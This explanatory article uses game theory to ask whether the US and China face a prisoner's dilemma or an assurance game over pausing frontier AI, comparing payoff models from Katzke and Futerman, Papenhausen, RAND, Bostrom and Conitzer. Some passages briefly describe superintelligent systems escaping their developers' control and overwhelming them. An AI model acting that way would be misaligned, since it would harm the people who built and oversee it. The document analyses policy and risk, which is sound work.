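# Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game: how states would decide whether to pause frontier AI

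## The two games and what each says about a pause

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are two models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's choices. In both, two players do better if both cooperate than if both compete. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player still gains by competing, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does too. Writers on AI policy have applied both models to whether the United States and China could stop building ever more powerful AI.

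The technology at issue is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military work. Its first developer might gain great wealth and military power, but might also lose control of the system, with disastrous results for everyone. A state *pauses* if it stops the development of the most capable AI systems within its reach, or holds that development below an agreed level. It *races* if it continues development at full speed.

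A pause in this sense would leave most AI unrestricted. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a treaty on all AI would be infeasible because military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems look nearly alike, and inspections to distinguish them would expose too many secrets. They would restrict only frontier general-purpose AI projects, which need enormous data centres that a rival can observe from outside. Separate agreements would cover autonomous drones, cyberwarfare tools and systems able to design biological weapons. If developers learned to spread training over many sites, or to use far less computing power, forbidden projects would be harder to tell from permitted ones.

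### Payoffs and best replies

In the simplest model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing, without seeing the other's choice. A state's payoff is R when both pause, T when it races alone, P when both race, and S when it pauses alone. The letters stand for reward, temptation, punishment and sucker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains. The numbers in the tables below only rank the outcomes, from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst. The ranking can reflect anything a government cares about, selfish or not.

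In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 2 by pausing and 3 by racing, so it races. If China races, the United States gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it still races. China faces the same payoffs, so it races too. Game theorists call racing a *dominant* move here because it is better whatever the rival does.

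A pair of moves is an *equilibrium* if neither state gains by changing its own move alone. Mutual pause is not an equilibrium here, since either state can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by racing. The outcomes in which only one state pauses are not equilibria either, because that state can go from 0 to 1 by racing. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, since a state that stopped would drop from 1 to 0. Both states therefore end up with 1, although both would have had 2 if they had paused.

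In an assurance game, R is larger than T, P is larger than S, and R is larger than P.

| Assurance game | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it pauses. If China races, the United States gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it races. So neither move is dominant. Mutual pause and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual pause. But mutual racing is just as stable, because a state that stopped alone would drop from 1 to 0.

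The two tables differ only in that the 3s and 2s have swapped places. The choice between the two models therefore depends on whether a government that knew its rival had stopped would rather build superintelligence alone or have nobody build it.

The two games also differ in what a government has to know. In a prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it needs to know only its own payoffs, because racing is better whatever the rival does. In an assurance game, it has to estimate what the rival will do, and so what the rival wants and fears. A pause also requires both states to be willing. If racing is dominant for China and the United States would pause only if China did, an American government that understands China's position will race too.

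Three other games come up in the debate:

- **Deadlock.** Racing is dominant, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but both states prefer mutual racing to mutual pause. Neither wants the agreement in the first place.
- **Harmony.** Pausing is the better move whatever the rival does. A government might see the choice this way if it thought its own project would only add to the danger.
- **Chicken.** Each state prefers to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races, like two drivers heading for each other who each want the other to swerve. Mutual racing is the worst outcome for both, and each tries to make the other give way.

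### Where the games came from

The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close military ties, had two colleagues play a version of the game a hundred times in a row to see whether real people would settle into what is now called the Nash equilibrium. The players did not, and John Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, each offered leniency for confessing, to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name first appeared in print in 1957.

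The assurance game is also commonly called the stag hunt, after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of men are hunting a stag, which they can catch only if all of them keep to their posts. A hare runs past. Any one of them can leave his post and catch it alone, but the rest then lose the stag. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to run off does better to chase the hare.

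The word "assurance" comes from the economist Amartya Sen. His *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), about how much a society should save for the future, compared two many-person games. Hammond (2008) describes both in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. The "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the "assurance problem", a player does best by cooperating if everyone else cooperates, and the difficulty is being sure that they will. Katzke and Futerman call the two-state version a "trust dilemma".

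The political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain why states that are content with the status quo may still arm against each other. He matched each outcome of the hunt to one in international politics. From best to worst, the outcomes for a state are mutual disarmament, being armed while others are disarmed, an arms race with a high risk of war, and being disarmed while others are armed. This is the order R, T, P, S, as in the second table.

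Jervis thought cooperation could fail even when it was everyone's first choice. A hunter may suspect that another doesn't understand the situation, will chase a rabbit on impulse, or distrusts a third member of the party. If he voices this suspicion, the others have more reason to expect him to leave. States face problems that the hunters don't. A government cannot bind its successors, so a rival that is content with an agreement today may turn against it under new leaders. Much of what a state does for its own safety also makes other states less safe, which is the "security dilemma" of Jervis's title.

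An example in one of Jervis's footnotes shows how easily planners can misdescribe their own game. A British army memorandum of 1903 considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, before Russia did. It compared the cases in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone, and both built, and it recommended building. It left out the case in which neither built, and Jervis judged that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Without that case, planners could not compare the payoff if neither built (R) with Britain's payoff from building alone (T).

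### Penalties or confidence

What a pause would require depends on which game the two states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone would have to change the payoffs, because confidence in the rival does not help. Even with perfect proof that China had stopped, an American government would race, since the first table gives it 3 for racing and 2 for pausing.

Armies long changed their own soldiers' incentives by executing deserters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives this example: a brave soldier may still run if he expects the rest of the line to run, but the threat of execution makes standing to fight the better choice. A penalty can change the first table in the same way, if its numbers are treated for a moment as quantities. Suppose a state that races while the other pauses can expect to lose 2 points, through sanctions or sabotage, for example. T falls from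 3 to 1, below R at 2, while P and S stay the same, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If the penalty falls on any state that races, even when both do, P also drops from 1 to −1, below S at 0. Pausing is then dominant, and the game is called harmony.

No world authority can impose the penalty on a great power, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between governments could outweigh stakes as high as national survival. Repeated dealings offer a partial substitute, because each side can respond to the other's racing by racing too. That works only if there is a next round, and a state that reached superintelligence first might not have to face one.

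In an assurance game, the payoffs already favour a joint pause, but the states lack confidence that others will pause. Inspections, satellite images and whistleblower reports change a government's estimate of which column of the second table it is in, without changing the payoffs. Inspection is also useful in a prisoner's dilemma, since states can't punish cheating they don't detect, but there it works only if detected cheating is penalised.

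How confident a state needs to be that the other will pause depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. In one version of the stag hunt from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hunter gets 4 from a shared stag, 3 from a hare whatever his partner does, and nothing if he waits for the stag alone. Waiting for the stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only if his partner is more than 75 percent likely to wait too. Two hunters who each put that probability at 70 percent will both hunt hares, although both would prefer to share a stag. Katzke and Futerman observe that the required probability is always below 100 percent, and that it falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. In their view, a pause could survive imperfect inspection because a race to superintelligence would be much worse than a joint halt.

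Jervis listed five things that make cooperation more likely in either game: larger gains from cooperating, smaller losses for a state that gets cheated, smaller gains from cheating, worse outcomes when everyone cheats, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. All but the last change the payoffs. He thought the fear of being cheated, the S in the table, was the biggest obstacle to cooperation between states. A hunter who will starve without a meal today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions.

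### The argument that racing always pays

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his widely read 2024 online essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of a year or more could then be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. He writes that an international treaty on safety "seems fanciful". In his view, a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave it permanently behind.

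His main argument against a treaty is that states would be too tempted to cheat. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. An agreement to have none would be fragile, since the first state to break it would be far more powerful than the others. He thinks a halt on AI would be fragile in the same way, because a lead of months would be decisive and the temptation to start a secret crash programme would be too great for any arrangement to last. He wants the United States to build a lead of perhaps two years, spend part of it on safety, and offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win.

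Similar reasoning had reached officials before the essay appeared. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas spread in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. In September 2024 Ivanka Trump reshared the essay. Brakel (2024) replied on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, that cooperating with China would serve the American national interest better. Two months later a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership in AI, but wanting to lead is a weaker position than holding that racing is the better choice whatever China does.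 In 2026 people were still making the stronger claim on social media, and one version added that an agreement would become feasible only if the chance of disaster were well above one half.

Aschenbrenner gives two motives for racing, the prize itself and the fear that others will go after it. Fear alone is enough to start a race in an assurance game. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the prize would tempt a state to race even when its rival has stopped, and that depends on how dangerous the prize is to the winner. Aschenbrenner grants that the danger is grave, but thinks a state with a comfortable lead could slow down at the critical moments and keep control.

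*The Manhattan Trap* starts from the same premise, that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence is that powerful, a rival might go to war to stop it, a system that escaped control could overwhelm the state that built it, and the few people in command of it could bring down American democracy. Winning the race would then be worse than having no race, which puts R above T. They concede that a state with these preferences may still race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold off if it put the chance of China building at 5 percent.

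*Please Don't Win the AI Race* goes further and argues that the United States should move first, because a credible American commitment to a moratorium would remove China's reason to accelerate. This is sound advice in an assurance game if China believes the commitment, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would let China get its best outcome by continuing to race.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on the assumption that states value survival above everything else, so that any appreciable chance of catastrophe outweighs the gains from victory. A government that valued victory more could accept a small chance of disaster and still prefer to race alone. In the RAND study *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) therefore do not commit to one game. In their model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the advantage of coming first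 outweighs the added danger of haste, and a game with two equilibria when the danger is greater.

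## One-round models: how large must the danger be?

A government that thinks superintelligence is somewhat dangerous may still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Recent models in which each state chooses only once indicate how much danger would turn that game into an assurance game. The threshold varies widely between models, mainly because they use different assumptions about what a state gains by winning and what it gives up by holding back.

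### The crossover probability

The simplest calculation is in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by the philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen (2026) on the forum LessWrong. It follows earlier posts by Katja Grace, who argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

In the model, a state gets W if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, L if the rival does so, and D if whoever builds it loses control. W is positive, while L and D are negative. If neither builds it, both get 0. The catastrophe probability, p, is the chance that whoever builds first loses control. If both states race, each is equally likely to finish first. Only the first system matters, because Papenhausen assumes that it could prevent or defeat any later one. In the post, L also equals −W, since the winner takes what the loser gives up.

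The table gives the payoffs when W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone (T) | (1 − p)W + pD | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both race (P) | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It pauses alone (S) | (1 − p)L + pD | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The 0.5, for instance, is the expected value of a 95 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 5 percent chance of losing 9 (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9). At 5 percent, T > R > P > S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, R > T and still P > S, so it is an assurance game.

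The change comes at the point where a state whose rival has paused would do equally well by pausing or racing. T is then 0, which means that (1 − p)W = p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss without its minus sign. Solving for p gives the crossover probability:

p* = 1/(1 + |D|/W)

With these payoffs, p* is 10 percent. It would be 50 percent if disaster were as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if disaster were 99 times as bad.

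Even far above the crossover, a state does better by racing if its rival races. P exceeds S by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, which is positive as long as p is below 1. This difference doesn't depend on D, because the rival's project brings the same danger whether or not the first state races. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race over time, the threshold for deploying AGI likewise doesn't depend on how bad the disaster would be, since waiting does nothing to prevent it. Fear of catastrophe can make a joint pause stable in these models, but it doesn't give a state enough reason to pause alone.

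### Why the fear of losing does not move the crossover

L does not appear in the formula for p* because the crossover compares a joint pause with racing alone, and in the model a state that races alone cannot lose. Suppose the United States regarded Chinese domination as twenty times worse than in the table, so that L = −20. At p = 20 percent, P would fall to −9.4 and S to −17.8, but R would still be 0 and T still −1, so the game would still be an assurance game. A pause would be harder to reach, though, because the United States would need to be more confident that China had stopped.

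Papenhausen was replying to a social-media post in which Hunter Ash argued that no agreement could work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If a rival built it in secret and kept control, a state that had paused would have nothing to retaliate with. This describes S and explains why no state wants to pause alone, but that is also true in an assurance game. A 50 percent threshold is right only for a state that thinks disaster would be no worse than victory would be good.

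Papenhausen also argues that the nuclear comparison can support an assurance game, because launching weapons is a different game from building them. If an arsenal costs 1 to build and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed rival, while two armed states take nothing from each other, then a state gets 1 if it alone builds, 0 if neither builds, −1 if both build and −2 if only its rival builds. These payoffs make building a prisoner's dilemma. For launching, Papenhausen assumes that each side can retaliate, but less strongly after being hit first. A state then gets 0 if neither launches, −2 if it alone launches, −4 if both launch and −5 if only its rival launches, which makes launching an assurance game. If building superintelligence is the same act as firing it, as Ash holds, the launching game is the better comparison.

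L does matter in two cases. One is when losing is much less bad than winning is good. If L were −0.5 and the other values stayed the same, the game would be a deadlock whenever p was below about 2.7 percent, because both states would prefer mutual racing to a joint pause. It would be a prisoner's dilemma between 2.7 and 10 percent, and an assurance game above that.

In the other case, a state that breaks a pause might still lose, because its rival could notice and restart its own project. If the cheater had a 75 percent chance of finishing first, the crossover in the table would fall from 10 to about 5 percent, and a worse L would lower it further. Fear of losing would then be a reason to keep the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on how devices built into AI chips could support agreements between states, relies on this uncertainty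 about winning. It values winning at no more than about 1.5 times the cooperative outcome and puts the chance of disaster without coordination at 10 percent or more. On those figures, a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 on winning before breaking an agreement was rational. This result follows if losing and disaster both count as zero. A state sure of winning could expect 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, against 1 for cooperating, so breaking the agreement is rational only if the chance of winning is at least 1/1.35, or about 74 percent.

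Both calculations are only loosely one-round, because the rival gets to respond. They also show that Papenhausen's formula depends heavily on the assumption that a state racing alone will win. Dropping that assumption strengthens the case for a pause.

### How much is winning worth?

The hardest number to defend in these models is the ratio of |D| to W. Papenhausen calls a ratio of nine "pretty conservative", because disaster would mean a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. At that ratio, the risk estimates of several AI company leaders already imply an assurance game. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10 percent or more, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the risk "probably non-negligible". But a treaty would depend on the views of governments. Also, a probability of 10 percent only just reaches the crossover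 at a ratio of nine, and is well short of it at a ratio of four, where p* is 20 percent.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, make the severity of disaster their main variable. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and let the harm from losing control be any multiple of that. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, Papenhausen's formula requires disaster to be about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. Their own thresholds also depend on which state is ahead, and they think there is currently limited room for a moratorium.

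The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes such as extinction or a permanent loss of control. Median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5 percent. These answers are consistent with 15 percent, but equally with 8 or 20, and either of those could fall on the other side of the crossover.

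States may also care more about winning than Papenhausen supposes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value winning 2 to 10 times as much as cooperation, while a state that mostly wanted to keep what it had would value winning only slightly more than cooperation. If disaster counts as zero and a lone racer is sure to win, the crossover is 50 percent when winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, 90 percent when it is worth ten times as much, and 33 percent at the paper's preferred limit of 1.5 times. All three are much higher than 10 percent because, under these assumptions, the most a state can lose is what it would have had by cooperating.

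Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, has made a case for valuing the prize very highly. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people who are already alive. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now living will die of something and a well-controlled superintelligence might cure ageing. Someone with a few decades left would lose those decades in a disaster but might gain centuries from success. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97 percent. In the formula, this means treating disaster as only about a thirtieth as bad as success is good.

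The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One problem with using average life expectancy is that a policy that would almost certainly kill everybody can still raise the average if it carries a small chance of enormously long lives. Bostrom doesn't offer the calculation as a verdict on policy. In a note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he left out the aim of minimising existential risk (threats to humanity's whole future) and that other important factors would need to be weighed.

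If governments did reason in Bostrom's way, the game might be a deadlock, in which both prefer a race to a pause, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A cure for ageing could reach Americans even if China found it first, so L might be positive. One reader of Papenhausen's post objected that rapid progress could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age. Papenhausen replied that government decision-makers aren't taking life extension into account, although heads of AI companies might be. The reader expected officials to start doing so at about the time they took extinction seriously, since both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously. If that is right, leaders who became more aware of superintelligence would raise their estimates of both |D| and W, which would not necessarily lower the crossover.

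### Racing against careful development

The model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND becomes an assurance game at a much lower level of danger, but its alternative to racing is careful development, which is much less demanding than a pause. One of the two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A, and the other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If at least one races, both lose c, which covers the harm from uncontrolled AI, misuse by people building weapons, and conflict between great powers.

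With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both develop carefully | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both race | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 4 |
| It is careful alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 2.4 |

If the rival is careful, racing raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. First place is worth 8 more than second, so the extra 20 percentage points bring an expected gain of 1.6. Racing is the better choice if this gain is larger than c. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. When c is larger than the left-hand side, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, and its payoffs are those of an assurance game.

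The left-hand side is at most half the difference between A and B, however much racing improves the odds, so a fairly small danger may be enough to make mutual care stable. If c is the extra probability of disaster multiplied by the resulting loss, and that loss is 90, or nine times the prize, racing needs to add only 1.8 percentage points of risk to make mutual care stable in the example.

A joint pause is harder to sustain than joint careful development, because two countries that pause give up both A and B, while two careful countries still have an even chance of A. Suppose a joint pause is worth 0 and a country that races alone is sure to come first. Racing alone is then worth 10 − c, so c has to exceed 10 before the game becomes an assurance game, compared with 1.6 for careful development. When c is between 6 and 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 6, both countries prefer a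 joint race to a joint pause, because racing gives each an average of 6 − c. If disaster is a loss of 90, a c of 10 corresponds to a risk of about 11 percent, close to the 10 percent in Papenhausen's example. The RAND study therefore gives more support to an agreement on safety standards than to an agreement to stop.

Careful development could even become dominant if haste made a country less likely to come first (x above one half) and first place were still worth more than second. Racing would then add danger and reduce the chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but they mention that haste might backfire if minor accidents provoked a public backlash that stalled development. They examine many rounds in a separate version of the model. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), still models the single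 round as a prisoner's dilemma. Its states have the option of sabotage, and both use it although cooperation would bring the most growth.

### When the prize and the danger grow together

Among other simplifications, Abraham and colleagues assume that c does not depend on A or B. Katzke and Futerman base their argument on the opposite assumption. They take two premises from advocates of racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and put their own survival first. They don't defend either premise, but aim to show that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

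For the advantage to be decisive, a superintelligence would have to arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. It would also have to overcome a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. From this Katzke and Futerman derive their three dangers of a race:

- **War.** A nuclear power about to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the other side's data centres before the project is finished. The United States could escape this danger if its rivals did not grasp what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but an undertaking that large would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but in that case the race would be close and there would be no time to spare for safety.
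- **Loss of control.** A sudden leap makes this more likely, because methods of control that worked on weaker systems may fail and there is little time to develop new ones.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

The threat of war especially affects T, because a state that had paused and saw its rival racing would have good reason to attack. Racing alone may therefore be less safe than it appears in Papenhausen's model. Concentrated power probably matters less to some governments than to others. Katzke and Futerman present it as the end of American liberal democracy, but the leaders of a one-party state might not see a similar result at home as a loss.

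They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and they don't need an estimate because of how they value the outcomes. In their example of a 10 percent risk of losing control against a 20 percent chance that China builds, they treat coming under China's power as no better than extinction and give winning no value beyond avoiding both. In the earlier formula, this means L equals D and W is zero. T is then negative for any p above zero, so even a tiny danger makes R larger than T. A state that wanted more than survival would have a W above zero and would need to estimate p.

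The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* does not match the text around it. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The cell where the row player cooperates and the column player defects reads "2,0", and the opposite cell reads "0,2". By the usual convention, the row player's payoff comes first. On that reading, if the other state cooperates, a state gets 10 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If the other state defects, it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is then dominant and the game is harmony. But Katzke and Futerman write that if one player defects, the other does better to defect too. Swapping the two mixed cells, or reading the column player's payoff first, gives R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which is the assurance game they describe.

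The error doesn't undermine the argument, but the size of the numbers matters. With the corrected table, a state should pause if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. In the example of 10 percent against 20, the United States would need to be more than 90 percent sure that China would pause. The race can be an assurance game in both cases, but a pause would be easy to reach in the first and very hard in the second.

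### If haste causes the danger, or coming first is worth less

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs they attribute to those who favour racing. They then revise one payoff at a time until they reach an assurance game, and their tables show which changes make the difference.

| Stage of the argument | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
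| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing makes disaster more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Coming first may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Haste adds to the danger. If systems improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a stronger one replaces it. Laws and institutions can't adapt at the same speed. A developer who dares not stop can make little use of tests that reveal a dangerous ability. For these reasons Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1. But T is still larger than R, so each state is still tempted to race if its rival stops, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

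The effect of haste may even work against a pause, because a state with no competitor would have time to be careful. Suppose, with the payoffs from Papenhausen's example, that the catastrophe probability p is 12 percent when both states race but 5 percent when one builds alone. If p were 12 percent in both cases, the game would be an assurance game. With 5 percent for the lone builder, T is 0.5 and R is 0, so it is a prisoner's dilemma again. The crossover between the two games depends on the danger that remains when nobody else is racing, which surveys about AI in general do not measure. Other ways of combining the two projects' risks can produce other games. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have lowered T at this stage too, since three of the dangers they list (misaligned systems, misuse and preventive war) also threaten a lone racer.

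Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower T only at the next step, and for a different reason. They argue that coming first may be worth less than people think. An AI far more capable than its rivals might bring dominance, but the leader may only ever be slightly ahead. Military power also depends on producing weapons in large numbers, which better software may not speed up very quickly. A rival could steal the leading model, since AI companies cannot yet keep out the best-resourced state hackers, or train its own system on the leader's outputs. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could open up a large lead, but it would also make it more likely that no one stayed in control. They say none of these arguments is conclusive.

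Roussel and colleagues likewise find that when the winner's advantage is smaller, a less severe disaster is enough to make a pause rational. In Papenhausen's formula, cutting W from 1 to 0.25 while disaster stays at −9 lowers the crossover from 10 to 2.7 percent. But disaster might not stay at −9. By Katzke and Futerman's own reasoning, a system too weak to overwhelm a rival's army is also less of a threat to the state that built it. If |D| shrank in the same proportion as W, the crossover would not move. Some of the prize also doesn't depend on beating a rival, since new medicines and faster growth would be worth having even if the rival got them six months later.

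In the third line, R and T are both 3, which is the border between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Racing is no better than pausing against a rival that pauses, but it is still better against one that races. The last step makes it an assurance game by raising R from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base this increase on what cooperating states could do, such as develop safety techniques, agree on standards and lower the risk of war. They ask readers to focus on the order of the numbers, not their size. But the order changes only because of how far they chose to move each number. If they had lowered T by half a point and raised R by a quarter, the same arguments would have left the game a prisoner's dilemma.

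They also leave open whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. Extinction may be so much worse than domination by a rival that even a small extra risk of it from joining the race would be too much. Their tables exclude this possibility by giving a state 1 for racing against a racing rival and 0 for pausing.

In Papenhausen's model, R, the value of a joint pause, is 0 because nothing is ever built. A temporary pause would have a higher R because both states would keep a chance of having the technology later, when they might know how to control it. If that chance were worth 0.3 to each of them, the crossover would fall from 10 percent to (1 − 0.3)/(1 + 9), or 7 percent. A state would have no reason to add the 0.3 if it expected the pause to be permanent or to end with its rival better placed than before.

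## How the danger adds up, and what changes when one state is ahead

Most of the one-round models count the danger only once. In the RAND study, the harm to each country is the same whether one of them races or both do, and Papenhausen assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. A state in these models therefore cannot make itself safer by stopping while its rival continues. If each project added its own danger, stopping would make the state safer, and racing might no longer be the best response to a rival that races. The models also mostly treat the two states as equals, although American developers have generally been ahead of Chinese ones.

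### Two ways to add up the danger

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares both assumptions about danger in one small game. The players, which can be companies or countries, decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Starting this process corresponds to racing. Conitzer wrote down the payoffs because he had heard people disagree about whether the decision was a prisoner's dilemma at a meeting organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026.

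A state gains 1 by racing and nothing from its rival's project. Every project does expected damage r to each state. If the damages add up, two projects do expected damage 2r to each state.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff if damages add | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 | r = 3/2, second project adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone (T) | 1 − r | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
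| Both race (P) | 1 − 2r | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| It pauses alone (S) | −r | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

At r = 1/4, racing is dominant and both states prefer mutual racing to a joint pause, so the game is a deadlock. At r = 3/4, racing is still dominant but both would prefer the joint pause, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2, a project hurts its builder more than it helps, so pausing is dominant and the game is harmony. An assurance game cannot arise when damages add in full, because a state's own project changes its payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does. If racing is the better reply to one of the rival's moves, it is the better reply to both.

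The last column assumes the opposite extreme, where self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, so a second project adds no danger to the first. At r = 3/2, this is an assurance game, because each state prefers a joint pause, but against a racing rival it gets −0.5 by racing and −1.5 by pausing. Conitzer thinks this case is closer to an argument people actually give for racing, that the rival will race anyway, so the danger will exist regardless and a state may as well have the benefits.

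He sets the value of a rival's success at 0 and says a positive or negative value would not matter for his argument. This value does not affect which move is better, but it can change which game the states are playing. If a rival's success were worth −1 to a state, mutual racing at r = 1/4 would be worth −0.5 instead of 0.5, and the deadlock would become a prisoner's dilemma.

### The flammable house

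Conitzer prefers to illustrate the assurance game with a story other than the stag hunt. Two people rent separate apartments in the same house. The builders seem to have cut corners and may have used extremely flammable materials. Both tenants like candles. If the materials are flammable and even one tenant lights candles, the whole house burns down.

A tenant living there alone would never take the risk. With two tenants, it can be an equilibrium for both to light candles. If the house is flammable, the neighbour's candles will burn it down anyway, so a tenant who gives up candles would not save it. Conitzer assumes that the tenants always escape, since otherwise it would make sense for them to move out, and people cannot leave the planet to get away from AI.

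Conitzer finds this equilibrium crazy, because not lighting candles looks like the obvious default. His best explanation for why anyone would end up in it is habit. The tenants used to light tiny candles, which never set anything on fire. Now the shops sell only very large ones, but each tenant still expects the other to light them. Similarly, AI developers are used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious systems, so they expect everyone to push ahead with self-improving ones. He thinks the new technology changes the game enough that the players should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

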